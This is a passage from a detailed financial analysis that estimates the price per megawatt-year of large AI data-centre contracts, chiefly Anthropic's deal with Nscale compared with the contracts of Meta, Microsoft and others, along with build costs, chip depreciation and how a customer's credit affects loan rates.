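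The change over the year is more informative, particularly since Meta signed during it. The backlog grew by about $77 billion, from a little over $55 billion, while CoreWeave earned roughly $10 billion in revenue, so it must have sold about $87 billion of new business. If the amount of unsold power stayed the same, that business took up the 1.7 gigawatts CoreWeave added, at about $10 million per megawatt-year over five years. The price would be about $14.5 million if unsold power grew by half a gigawatt, or about $7.9 million if it shrank by the same amount.

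### Evidence from the cost of building

The capital cost per megawatt gives another lower limit on the price, because a supplier that wants to stay in business won't knowingly rent out capacity for less than it costs. CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave had 590 megawatts of active power in September 2025 and about 1 gigawatt in March 2026, so it probably began the year with about 800 megawatts. It expects to end the year with at least 1.85 gigawatts, which works out to about $36 million per megawatt added. The true cost could be lower, because some of the money pays for chips that will start work in 2027, or higher, because landlords paid for some of the buildings.

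Nebius told investors that its second-quarter contracts pay back their cost in 22 months. A megawatt that earns $20 million to $25 million a year brings in $37 million to $46 million over that period. The capital cost per megawatt can't be much more than this, and it is less if Nebius subtracts running costs before calculating payback.

Suppose a megawatt costs $36 million to $46 million, the supplier needs a 10 percent annual return, and the equipment is worth nothing at the end of the contract. Over five years, the supplier has to collect $9.5 million to $12.1 million a year. Electricity, building rent and staff add about $2 million a year, which brings the annual price to between $11.5 million and $14.1 million. Over six years, the price falls to between $10.3 million and $12.6 million a year because the supplier has an extra year to recover its money. If the chips still have some value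 afterwards, the supplier can accept less.

### The likely range for Meta

The cost calculation and Nebius's average price give nearly the same lower limit for the Nebius contract, which makes the range of $12 million to $20 million per megawatt a bit more credible. A single guess would be about $15 million per megawatt, which implies 160 megawatts.

For CoreWeave, $10 million to $17 million per megawatt per year seems reasonable. The lower end matches both the growth in CoreWeave's backlog and the six-year cost. The upper end is the $20 million limit from Nebius, reduced because the CoreWeave contract is about a year longer and may include older chips. At these prices, Meta would get 206 to 350 megawatts over six years. The middle of the range is about $13 million, or 270 megawatts.

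Anthropic's price falls inside both ranges, though close to the top of CoreWeave's. Meta probably pays CoreWeave less per megawatt than Anthropic pays Nscale. Meta could easily be paying Nebius more or less than Anthropic's price, with a somewhat lower price only slightly more likely.

The contract dates would explain part of any difference. CoreWeave's management said its prices rose by about 25 percent in July 2026 and by another 10 percent later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. Prices for long contracts probably rose less. If they rose by 10 to 25 percent between March and August, Anthropic's contract would have cost $13.0 million to $14.8 million per megawatt-year in March, close to the estimates for Meta. But Nebius is also due to start supplying Meta in early 2027, while Anthropic has to wait until late that year, and customers who need computing badly will pay more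 to get it earlier.

In all of these estimates, it is unclear whether a megawatt includes the power used for cooling. If Nebius counts only the power that reaches the computers and Nscale's 460 megawatts include cooling, Meta's $15 million should be compared with Anthropic's adjusted price of $20.4 million. If instead Nebius includes cooling, at a ratio of 1.2, and Nscale does not, Meta's price rises to $18 million, compared with Anthropic's $16.3 million.

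In the table below, "disclosed" means one of the companies published the information, "reported" means it comes from the press, and "inferred" means it is a calculation or estimate.

| | Anthropic and Nscale | Meta and Nebius | Meta and CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or announced | August 25, 2026 (disclosed) | March 16, 2026 (disclosed) | March 31, 2026 (disclosed) |
| Contract value | Up to about $44.6 billion (disclosed) | $12 billion (disclosed) | About $21 billion (disclosed) |
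| Purchase backstop | None known | Up to $15 billion more (disclosed) | None known |
| Start | Late 2027 (reported) | Early 2027 (disclosed) | 2027 (reported) |
| Length or end | Six years (reported) | Five years (disclosed) | April and December 2032 (disclosed) |
| Chips | Vera Rubin (reported) | Vera Rubin (disclosed) | Some Vera Rubin (disclosed), perhaps older chips too (inferred) |
| Site | Monarch campus, West Virginia (disclosed) | Several, unnamed (disclosed) | Several, unnamed (disclosed) |
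| Contracted megawatts | About 460 (reported) | 120 to 200 (inferred) | 206 to 350 (inferred) |
| Megawatts at which the price equals Anthropic's | Not applicable | 147 (inferred) | 215 to 258 (inferred) |
| Price per megawatt-year | $16.3 million (inferred) | $12 million to $20 million (inferred) | $10 million to $17 million (inferred) |

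## Large computing contracts that state their megawatts

The estimates for Meta depend on guesses about capacity. Nscale's other contracts allow a firmer test of Anthropic's price, because Nscale publishes both their total value and the megawatts they cover. At the end of August 2026 it had $103.4 billion of contracts on 1.37 gigawatts, with the average length of 5.7 years that The Energy Mag took from documents for investors. The same division as before gives:

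$103.4 billion ÷ (1,370 megawatts × 5.7 years) ≈ $13.2 million per megawatt-year

Anthropic's contract raises this average, since it accounts for a third of the megawatts and 43 percent of the dollars. Without its $44.6 billion and 460 megawatts, the remaining contracts total $58.8 billion for about 910 megawatts. Anthropic's contract lasts six years, longer than the overall average of 5.7, so the others must average about 5.5 years, whether weighted by dollars or by megawatts. Nscale's other customers therefore pay about $11.7 million per megawatt-year, and Anthropic pays 39 percent more.

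The contract length is the least certain number here. Nscale may have taken a simple average, in which a small three-year rental counts as much as Anthropic's whole building. If the other contracts really average five years, their price is $12.9 million, and if they average six, it is $10.8 million. Their price would equal Anthropic's only if they averaged just under four years. That seems very unlikely, because most of the money comes from Microsoft, which signed for five years at the one site where the length is public.

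### Prices before and after August 2026

Nscale's figures from early August, before Anthropic signed, show $51 billion of contracts on 831 megawatts. Over 5.5 years, that is $11.2 million per megawatt-year, a second estimate that doesn't require subtracting anything.

This is a little lower than $11.7 million because Nscale also signed other customers in August, which The Energy Mag describes as AI developers. Without Anthropic, the month's growth was about $7.8 billion on 79 megawatts. The other new customers pay $16.5 million per megawatt-year if their contracts last six years, almost the same as Anthropic, or $19.7 million if they last five.

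Small errors in the totals can change this estimate a lot, because it is based on the difference between them. If the $51 billion is off by half a billion and Anthropic's capacity by 5 megawatts, the six-year price could be anywhere from $14.5 million to $18.7 million. Even the bottom of that range is well above what Nscale's earlier customers pay. Anthropic's price therefore looks high compared with Nscale's older contracts, but ordinary compared with the ones Nscale signed in the same month.

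Nscale's contract total had grown another $2.4 billion by November, but the capacity and the number of chips stayed the same, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). Rounding could hide about 10 megawatts of new capacity, worth roughly $1 billion at Anthropic's price. The rest of the increase probably came from longer terms, higher prices or extra services.

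### Nscale's contracts with Microsoft

Microsoft signed orders with Nscale between September 2025 and April 2026. They are worth up to $43.8 billion and run until December 2033 at the latest, not counting possible extensions, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). Microsoft therefore accounts for about 86 percent of the $51 billion that Nscale had under contract in early August, so the $11.2 million average mostly reflects Microsoft's price.

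The first order was the five-year, $6.2 billion contract for Narvik, in northern Norway. Aker (2025) announced staged deliveries from 2026 but did not state the megawatts, which can be estimated well from later documents. Microsoft and Nscale expanded the campus to 230 megawatts in April 2026, and lenders are financing it in two roughly equal parts. Latham & Watkins (2026), Nscale's lawyers, describe a 108-megawatt data center, and The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $790M Financing for Microsoft-Backed Norway AI Campus* (2026) reports an optional second loan for another 115 megawatts.

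It isn't certain which part houses the chips from the 2025 order, but either part must be between 108 and 122 megawatts if the two add up to 230. Microsoft's price at Narvik is therefore between $10.2 million and $11.5 million per megawatt-year, or $10.8 million at 115 megawatts. If Nscale delivers evenly over the first year and the contract still ends after five, the price at 115 megawatts rises to $12.0 million.

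Narvik became part of a larger plan a month later. Nscale (2025) listed four sites where it would install GB300 chips for Microsoft:

- Texas, with about 104,000 chips on about 240 megawatts
- Narvik, with about 52,000 chips
- Loughton, near London, with about 23,000 chips on 50 megawatts
- Sines, in Portugal, with about 12,600 chips

If Sines has the same ratio of chips to power as the Texas site, it needs about 29 megawatts, which brings the total for the four sites to roughly 434 megawatts. SiliconANGLE reported a maximum of $24 billion for the package. If the five-year term at Narvik applies to all four sites, that maximum is $11.1 million per megawatt per year.

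Microsoft confirmed in October 2026 that it had left the Loughton project, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). ServerNews attributes the decision to a grid connection delay that had pushed the expected power supply into the 2030s. Meanwhile, Microsoft ordered more than 66,000 Rubin chips for Portugal and more than 30,000 for Narvik. Nscale (2026) announced the Narvik order in April.

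Nscale must also have canceled some of its planned GB300 chips or replaced them with Vera Rubin. The 2025 list adds up to about 192,000 GB300s, but by early August Nscale had only about 95,000 chips of all older types running or under contract, based on totals in The Next Web. Texas and Narvik alone would need 156,000. The prices from 2025 may therefore no longer apply at every site.

The total is safer to use because it doesn't depend on which chips go where. Texas (240 megawatts), Narvik (230) and Portugal (about 229) add up to roughly 700 megawatts, excluding Loughton. At that capacity, $43.8 billion over 5.5 years is $11.4 million per megawatt-year.

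The table collects the prices at Nscale. "Estimated" and "assumed" mark the numbers that neither the companies nor the press have published.

| Nscale's customers | Contract value | Megawatts | Years | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $45 billion | 460 | 6 | $16.3 million |
| All customers, end of August 2026 | $103.4 billion | 1,370 | 5.7 | $13.2 million |
| All customers except Anthropic | $58.8 billion | 910 | 5.5 (estimated) | $11.7 million |
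| All customers, early August 2026 | $51 billion | 831 | 5.5 (assumed) | $11.2 million |
| Other customers added in August 2026 | $7.8 billion (estimated) | 79 (estimated) | 6 (assumed) | $16.5 million |
| Microsoft, all current sites | $43.8 billion | 700 (estimated) | 5.5 (assumed) | $11.4 million |
| Microsoft, four sites planned in 2025 | $24 billion | 434 (estimated) | 5 (assumed) | $11.1 million |
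| Microsoft, first Narvik order | $6.2 billion | 115 (estimated) | 5 | $10.8 million |

The Microsoft rows overlap, so they don't independently confirm one another. But only a large error in the dollars, megawatts or contract lengths would bring Microsoft's price up to Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX and Volta

Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers would show whether Nscale charges it an unusual price. Two of them come close to providing the necessary figures.

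Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029. According to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*, Anthropic gets all 300 megawatts of the Colossus 1 data center near Memphis, with more than 220,000 graphics processors, and some capacity in its successor, Colossus 2. Dividing $15 billion by 300 megawatts would give $50 million per megawatt-year, which is far too high because part of the money pays for Colossus 2.

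At Nscale's price, $15 billion a year would buy about 920 megawatts, so Anthropic would need 620 megawatts of Colossus 2 to match that price. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, according to EconoTimes. Unless SpaceX has given Anthropic more than half of that, Anthropic pays it more per megawatt than it will pay Nscale. A higher price would make sense because the machines in Colossus 1 were already running and Anthropic isn't tied to them for six years. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, which also makes it a poor guide to what a long commitment should cost.

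The Volta contract is a much better match. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay Volta $10 billion over six years for capacity in a Norwegian data center, Verdict reports. The customer, month and length are the same as in the Nscale deal, but the megawatt figure is missing. Volta charges less per megawatt than Nscale if it is providing more than 102 megawatts.

### What else differs between the contracts

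Nscale's earlier contracts averaged $11.2 million per megawatt-year, and Anthropic's costs $16.3 million. We should subtract any part of the $5.1 million gap that comes from other differences between the contracts before attributing the rest to the customer.

Newer chips explain very little of the difference in price. Of the 289,000 chips that Nscale had running or under contract in early August, 194,000 were Vera Rubin. At Nvidia's maximum of 3.15 kilowatts per chip, those would draw about 611 of the 831 megawatts, so the $11.2 million is mostly a price for Vera Rubin capacity. If the older chips cost the same per megawatt as at Narvik, the Vera Rubin capacity averages $11.3 million per megawatt.

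The signing date probably matters most, because chips were scarce in the summer of 2026. The comparison with Meta used an assumed increase of 10 to 25 percent in the price of long contracts between March and August. Applying the same increase here adds $1.1 million to $2.8 million. The figure could be higher, since Microsoft placed its first orders earlier, in September and October 2025. Delivery dates explain less, because Microsoft's Vera Rubin chips in Portugal are due to start running in late 2027, about when Anthropic's are.

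Power is more expensive to arrange in West Virginia than at Narvik, where Nscale uses hydropower from the grid. At Monarch it has to build a gas-fired power plant, with about 1.5 megawatts of generators for every megawatt of computing if it follows the plan for the first three buildings. If generators cost $2 million per megawatt and Nscale recovers the whole cost within six years at a 10 percent return, they add about $0.7 million a year to the price of each rented megawatt. This is close to an upper limit, because generators last much longer than six years and a site on the grid has connection costs of its own.

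The contracts may also treat electricity differently. If Microsoft pays its own electricity bills and Anthropic's rent includes them, electricity accounts for about $0.6 million of the gap. If the reverse is true, the real gap is larger than it looks. The local price of power matters less, since each cent per kilowatt-hour adds only about $0.1 million per megawatt-year, including cooling.

Microsoft may have paid for some of its capacity in advance, in which case its low price understates what it effectively pays. According to Aker's announcement, cash from the Narvik agreement would help pay for construction. That could mean a prepayment, or just that revenue from the first chips in service would help fund the later ones. If Microsoft had to pay a fifth of the total a year before service began, its price would be equivalent to one about 8 percent higher with even payments, assuming a 10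 percent cost of capital. That would add another $0.9 million.

| Difference | Change to the earlier price of $11.2 million |
|---|---|
| Newer chips | +$0.1 million |
| Later signing date | +$1.1 million to +$2.8 million |
| Power plant at the site | 0 to +$0.7 million |
| Electricity included in Anthropic's rent only | 0 to +$0.6 million |
| Prepayment by Microsoft | 0 to +$0.9 million |
| Adjusted price | $12.4 million to $16.3 million |

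The adjustments close the whole gap only if every one is at its maximum, which is unlikely. The smallest adjustments leave a gap of $3.9 million, and the middle of each range leaves about $2 million, or 12 percent of Anthropic's price.

Service levels could account for some of that, but too little information is public to calculate how much. Anthropic can end its agreements if Nscale misses certain milestones or fails to meet strict availability standards, according to 李. The equivalent terms in Microsoft's contracts aren't public. If, for example, Nscale had to keep 5 percent more equipment in reserve for Anthropic than for Microsoft, and charged for it in proportion, the price would rise by about $0.8 million.

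Anthropic also obtained rights to more of the campus. ServerNews reports that it used one of them on September 29, which gave the two companies 60 days to negotiate over the second building, and that signing for that building would open a similar right to the third. Such priority has some value when computing is scarce, but less than an option at a fixed price, because the companies still have to agree on terms.

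The rest of the gap may come from the customer, partly because lenders may charge more to finance a building rented to Anthropic than one rented to Microsoft. Nscale's contracts can't confirm this, because Microsoft signed all its orders by April 2026 and the customers who signed in August were AI developers. The August prices could be high because prices had risen for everyone by then, or because AI developers pay more than Microsoft at any time.

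A large Microsoft order from the summer would help separate the two explanations, but Microsoft was cutting back at Nscale by then. Microsoft and Google both turned down the capacity that Anthropic took, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). They may have found it too expensive or doubted that Nscale could build it on time. ServerNews, citing an unnamed source, reports that Microsoft also decided against an expansion in Texas that would have more than doubled its contract there. Nscale is now negotiating with other large customers for that capacity. Their prices would be a useful comparison, especially if one of them borrows as cheaply as Microsoft.

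## What the rent has to cover

Anthropic's rent has to repay what Nscale spends on the chips, the building and the power plant. It also has to cover running costs and leave a return for lenders and shareholders. At the $44.6 billion maximum, the rent is about $7.4 billion a year, or $16.2 million per megawatt.

### What a megawatt costs to build

The campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to planning documents reported by The Next Web. For 1.35 gigawatts, that is about $53 million per megawatt, with $35 million for chips and $18 million for everything else.

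Anthropic's building should account for about a third of the $71 billion total, or about $24 billion. Nscale's *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia* gives the first phase's computing capacity as 1.38 gigawatts, exactly three times Anthropic's 460 megawatts.

The cost without chips fits what Nscale has published. Nscale advertises "more than $20 billion" of capital investment at the site, which pays for the campus and the power plant but not the chips, according to measuredai, in *Microsoft's Monarch Option*. Subtracting $47 billion from $71 billion leaves $24 billion for the same things. (It is a coincidence that this equals the cost of Anthropic's building with its chips.)

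Nscale may have based its chip cost on a rough estimate from Nvidia instead of a quote for Vera Rubin. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The planning documents closely match both figures.

Using recent prices for Nvidia's racks, measuredai estimates a higher cost of roughly $50 billion in servers for "about a gigawatt", or about $50 million per megawatt. If "about a gigawatt" means the whole 1.35 gigawatts, the cost is only $37 million per megawatt.

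### Why Nscale's latest figure is higher

Nscale said in its November prospectus that the Anthropic campus still needed at least $30 billion, Dina reports. If all of that is for Anthropic's 460 megawatts, the cost is at least $65 million per megawatt. The building would then cost about $6 billion more than the planning documents suggest.

More expensive servers could explain the whole difference. At $50 million per megawatt, servers for 460 megawatts cost $23 billion, and the building's share of the other costs adds $8 billion, for a total of $31 billion.

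Nscale may also be paying early for things that all three buildings will share. Caterpillar is due to deliver 2 gigawatts of gas generators between September 2026 and August 2027, according to measuredai, so Nscale is buying most of the campus's generators before the first building opens. At an assumed $2 million per megawatt, the full 2.16-gigawatt plant costs $4.3 billion, and two thirds of that, or $2.9 billion, is for the other two buildings. Interest during construction could add $1.2 billion, assuming a 10 percent rate on $24 billion for half a year. These two costs would explain about two thirds of the gap, and a 14 percent increase in chip prices would explain the rest.

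The reason for the difference matters for Nscale's profit. Nscale can later earn money from other tenants on generators it bought early, but it has to cover a higher chip price out of Anthropic's rent. I would give the $30 billion more weight, since it is the later figure and Nscale is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. But some of it may pay for more than Anthropic's building, so the calculations below use both $24 billion and $30 billion.

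### Running costs

The permit application for Monarch's gas-fired power plant lists a capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, according to Ross's *Point Pleasant data center*. Each of the three buildings needs about 600 megawatts at peak, measuredai reports. That is 30 percent more than the 460 megawatts Anthropic is renting, which is strong evidence that the 460 megawatts is IT load and the difference is for cooling and losses. Cooling needs so much power partly because the site uses dry coolers, which save water but generally need more electricity than evaporative towers.

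A plant of about 2 gigawatts burns 300 million to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, according to the same account. At an assumed $4 per thousand cubic feet, the campus would spend $440 million to $580 million a year on gas, or $0.3 million to $0.4 million per contracted megawatt. Engine maintenance might add $0.1 million per megawatt. Even if gas doubled in price, the extra cost would be about 2 percent of the rent.

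Repairs probably cost more than fuel. A rack of 72 processors has thousands of parts that can fail, and Nscale has to keep spares and pay for technical support. If repairs cost 3 percent of the hardware's price each year, they come to between $1.0 million and $1.4 million per megawatt annually.

| Running cost | Basis | Per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| Gas and engine maintenance | Gas at $4 per thousand cubic feet | $0.5 million |
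| Repairs, spares and support | 3 percent of the hardware's price | $1.0 million to $1.4 million |
| Staff | 500 people at $200,000 each for the campus | $0.1 million |
| State and local taxes | Nscale's estimate of $80 million a year for the campus | $0.1 million |
| Insurance, network links and software | Assumed | $0.3 million |
| Total | | $2.0 million to $2.4 million |

The $80 million tax estimate may be too low. It is only 0.1 percent of the value of a $71 billion campus, and West Virginia gives the project no property-tax holiday, according to measuredai. A 1 percent tax would cost about $0.5 million per megawatt.

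With running costs of $2.0 million to $2.4 million, Nscale would keep about 85 percent of the rent before depreciation and interest. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it.

### The margin Nscale shows investors

Nscale's own figures imply a lower margin. The company has told investors that it could earn about $13.6 billion a year on revenue of $18.1 billion, according to The Next Web. That is a 75 percent margin before depreciation and interest. At Anthropic's price, it would put running costs at about $4.0 million per megawatt.

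Nscale calls these figures illustrative rather than formal guidance. The $18.1 billion is apparently the $103 billion contract book divided by the average term of 5.7 years. Nscale would reach it only if every contract were running at full capacity at the same time. That may never happen, because the sites open in different years and some early contracts could end before the last sites are full.

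Nscale is far from a 75 percent margin. Rijo reports that in the first half of 2026 it took in $140.6 million and spent $189.6 million, before depreciation, to provide its services. Some of this shortfall is normal for a company opening new sites, since it has to hire staff and pay for buildings before customers pay rent.

Still, a 75 percent margin could be too low for Monarch. Nscale rents some of its other data centers, including one in Texas where Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860 million of its lease payments, and that rent is a running cost that reduces the margin. At Monarch, Nscale owns the building and the power plant, so they add to its capital cost instead. A margin between 75 and 85 percent seems reasonable if the site works properly.

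### The return over six years

At a 75 percent margin, Nscale keeps about $5.6 billion of Anthropic's $7.4 billion a year. Over six years that comes to $33.5 billion, only $3.5 billion more than the $30 billion Nscale would have spent.

The yearly return is the interest rate at which those payments would exactly pay off a loan for the same amount. If the equipment is worth nothing at the end, the rate r solves:

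$30 billion = $5.58 billion × [1 − (1 + r)⁻⁶] ÷ r

The answer is about 3.2 percent. On $24 billion, it is 10.4 percent.

The formula treats each year's money as arriving at the end of the year. Anthropic will presumably pay throughout the year, which raises Nscale's return, but Nscale has to buy the equipment before service starts, which lowers it. The two effects cancel if Nscale pays for the equipment half a year before service starts, on average. If it pays a full year before, the returns fall to 2.8 percent and 9.0 percent.

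| Share of rent left after running costs | Return on $24 billion | Return on $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 65 percent | 5.7% | −1.0% |
| 75 percent | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| 85 percent | 14.9% | 7.1% |

A reasonable target return for a project like this is about 10 percent, though the right figure depends on what lenders charge. To earn that on $30 billion within six years, Nscale would have to charge Anthropic about $19 million per megawatt-year. On $24 billion, it would have to charge $16.0 million, which is very close to the actual price. Nscale may have set the rent using costs like those in the planning documents. If so, a later rise in chip prices would reduce its profit unless the contract lets it pass the increase on.

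The calculation also helps explain why Anthropic pays more than Microsoft. If Anthropic paid what Microsoft pays across its Nscale sites, $11.4 million per megawatt a year, its building would bring in about $31.5 billion over six years. After running costs of $4.0 million per megawatt a year, about $20 billion would be left, less than even the lower construction cost. Nscale presumably paid less for the hardware in its earlier projects, or is relying on income after Microsoft's contracts end.

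### What has to be left at the end

If Nscale spends $30 billion and keeps 75 percent of the rent, its equipment must still be worth about $10.1 billion after six years for it to earn 10 percent. Nscale could recover that value by selling the equipment or renting it out again.

If running costs stay the same and the equipment is worthless when the renewal ends, Nscale would need a renewal of three years at 80 percent of the original rent, or two years at slightly more than the original rent. Rent that high seems unlikely for six-year-old chips unless computing is very scarce.

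But the building and the power plant should last much longer than the chips. The share in the planning documents implies that they account for about $8 billion of Nscale's spending on Anthropic's building. If they keep three quarters of their value, they provide $6 billion of the $10.1 billion. The chips then have to be worth $4.1 billion, or 19 percent of the $22 billion Nscale would have paid for them. They would reach that value if their price fell about 24 percent a year.

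| Value left after six years | Return on $30 billion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2% |
| Building and power plant worth $6 billion, chips worth nothing | 7.6% |
| The same, with chips losing 35 percent of their value a year | 8.6% |
| The same, with chips losing 20 percent of their value a year | 10.9% |

So the return depends more on whether the building and power plant hold their value than on the resale price of the chips. The remote location puts that value at risk. State law limits exports to 10 percent of the power generated, and the campus will have no grid connection at first, measuredai reports. If demand for AI computing at Monarch disappeared, Nscale could sell little of the electricity to anyone else. The plant consists of 864 engines, each with a 2.5-megawatt generator, so Nscale could sell them individually, though probably at a discount.

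The building may also need work before it can hold newer chips. Vera Rubin racks already draw much more power than Blackwell racks, and data centers are moving to a different internal voltage. A new tenant in 2033 might need different power equipment and cooling, and Nscale would have to pay for both out of the remaining value.

### How long AI chips keep their value

Lenders and accountants disagree about how long chips stay useful. Much of the financing for AI chips is based on a useful life of five to six years, according to Todorova, who warns that the chips could lose value faster. measuredai estimates that a graphics processor has a life of around four years in the neocloud business.

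In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too long a life. Some used as long as six years, while Nvidia releases new products every two to three. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, gave a counterexample the same month. He said that when a contract for some H100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price.

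Both can be right, since a chip can still work but not be worth the electricity and space it uses. At a site with limited power, the owner has to compare what an old chip earns with what a new one could earn in its place.

Suppose new chips cost $35 million to $48 million per megawatt and rent for $16.2 million per megawatt a year. Recovering their cost over six years at a 10 percent return takes $8 million to $11 million a year, which leaves about $5 million to $8 million of the rent. If old and new chips cost the same to run, replacing the old ones makes sense once they earn less than that remainder, which is between a third and a half of the rent for new chips.

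If customers paid strictly for the work done, this would happen once new chips did two to three times as much work per megawatt. Nvidia advertises much larger improvements, claiming that Vera Rubin can cut the cost of producing AI output to as little as a tenth of Blackwell's, although that figure applies to workloads Nvidia chose. By this reasoning, some chips would become obsolete within a few years.

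Actual rents are a better guide than Nvidia's claims, and they have held up well. Nebius earns an average of about $12 million per megawatt from its 2026 capacity, which is mostly older chips. That is above the replacement point of $5 million to $8 million. CoreWeave and Nebius also reported rising prices in the summer of 2026, when customers already knew that Vera Rubin was coming.

However, these rents come from a shortage. Anthropic's contract will end around late 2033, and by then Nvidia will probably have released several more generations of chips. If the shortage is over, customers will have little reason to pay much for Vera Rubin. I would therefore assume the chips will be worth roughly 5 to 20 percent of their original price. At the bottom of that range, Nscale's return on $30 billion is about 8 percent, provided the building and power plant are still worth $6 billion.

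Anthropic bears most of the risk that the chips will lose value during the six-year contract. In 2033 it will pay the same rent for six-year-old chips as it paid when they were new, even if other suppliers are offering much more computing for the same money. This is one reason a supplier might accept a lower price for a longer contract. Nscale bears the risk only after the contract ends, or earlier if Anthropic stops paying.

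### How CoreWeave and Nebius compare

Nscale's cost per megawatt looks high next to its competitors' partly because CoreWeave rents many of its buildings, which keeps much of their cost out of its capital spending. CoreWeave's 2026 capital spending works out to about $36 million per megawatt added, and Nebius's contracts imply at most $37 million to $46 million. In the planning documents, the chips alone at Monarch cost $35 million per megawatt, almost the same as CoreWeave's total.

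The same difference affects margins. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave reported an adjusted margin of 61 percent before depreciation and interest. If Nscale rented the Monarch building and power plant for 10 percent of their cost each year, the rent would be about $1.7 million per megawatt, or 11 percent of what Anthropic pays. That would lower a 75 percent margin to 64 percent, close to CoreWeave's.

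A 75 percent margin therefore looks optimistic for Nscale as a whole, which rents some of its sites. In February 2026, Nebius forecast an even lower adjusted margin for the year, about 40 percent, though it was growing very quickly and was paying for staff and sites that weren't yet bringing in much revenue.

The companies' profits after depreciation are harder to compare because they don't assume the same chip life. In their 2024 accounts, CoreWeave spread the cost of its servers over six years and Nebius over four. Applying both periods to Anthropic's building shows how much this matters:

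| Yearly result at a cost of $30 billion | Six-year chip life | Four-year chip life |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $7.4 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Running costs | −$1.9 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| Depreciation of chips | −$3.7 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| Depreciation of building and power plant over 20 years | −$0.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Profit before interest and tax | $1.5 billion | −$0.3 billion |

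The four-year column covers only the first four years. After that, the chips are fully depreciated and yearly profit rises to about $5.2 billion. The cash is the same in both cases, so the choice of depreciation period affects only the timing of reported profit.

Interest could use up all the profit even if the chips last six years. CoreWeave's net interest expense in the third quarter of 2025 was $311 million, or 23 percent of its revenue. If Nscale spent the same share of Anthropic's rent on interest, it would pay $1.7 billion a year, slightly more than the $1.5 billion of profit in the table. CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, and interest was a major reason.

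The return calculation doesn't subtract interest, because it measures what the project earns for lenders and shareholders together. If the project earns 7 percent and lenders charge 9 percent, borrowing more makes the shareholders worse off. If the project costs $30 billion, Nscale's shareholders therefore need either cheap loans or a building that another customer will want in 2033.

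## How the customer's credit affects the price

Nscale's interest rate depends partly on Anthropic's credit, because lenders expect to be repaid from Anthropic's rent. A neocloud with poor credit can get a moderate rate if its customer has strong credit. CoreWeave's loans are the best evidence of how much a customer's credit matters, because it has borrowed against contracts with several customers.

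### Borrowing against a signed contract

CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary for one contract or a small group of contracts. The subsidiary borrows money to buy the chips from CoreWeave and pledges the chips and the contract to the lenders. The loan is usually a delayed draw term loan, which the subsidiary draws in stages as the equipment arrives. CoreWeave signed one for $8.5 billion in March 2026 and owed about $4.6 billion on it by the end of September, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

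The customer's payments go into an account set aside for that deal. The lenders take their interest and principal first, and CoreWeave gets what is left. If CoreWeave goes bankrupt, the lenders behind the March loan can also keep the leftover cash from reaching it, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The lenders may therefore be repaid even if CoreWeave fails, provided someone keeps the machines running and the customer keeps paying.

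Lenders rarely cover the full cost of the equipment. CoreWeave's seven loans of this kind finance 60 to 90 percent of it, and CoreWeave pays for the rest. Under two of the older loans, the cash expected from the contracts should also stay at 1.4 times the remaining debt payments, as a safety margin.

The chips are weaker security than the contract because they lose value quickly and a lender might have to sell them in a bad market. Meta's contracts behind the March loan are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), so the loan is at most 45 percent of what Meta is due to pay.

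### What lenders charge for different customers

CoreWeave announced that the March loan carries a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent, or a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the main US benchmark for short-term borrowing. Moody's rated the loan A3, which is investment grade, although the rating agencies rate CoreWeave itself as junk. Many insurers and pension funds require an investment-grade rating.

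CoreWeave completed a second loan secured by a Meta contract in December, for $4.35 billion over six years. Investors offered to lend more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款* (2026). The banks first marketed the loan at 3.25 percentage points above the benchmark, for a yield of at least 7.6 percent, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). They then lowered the margin to 3 points, which implies a yield of about 7.4 percent.

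The best comparison is a $3.1 billion loan from May 2026 with a term of about five and a half years. CoreWeave described the two customers behind it as large and "non-investment grade" but did not name them. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, twice the margin on the March loan.

| CoreWeave loan | Customer | Size | Rating | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Meta | $8.5 billion | A3 | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed |
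| May 2026 | Two with weaker credit | $3.1 billion | Ba2 | SOFR + 4.5 points, or roughly 8% (estimated) |
| December 2026 | Meta | $4.35 billion | Investment grade | Benchmark + 3 points, or about 7.4% (estimated) |

The 2.25-point difference between the first two loans may understate the effect of the customer's credit. The May lenders charged more even though CoreWeave guarantees their loan with its own assets, which it doesn't do for the March loan.

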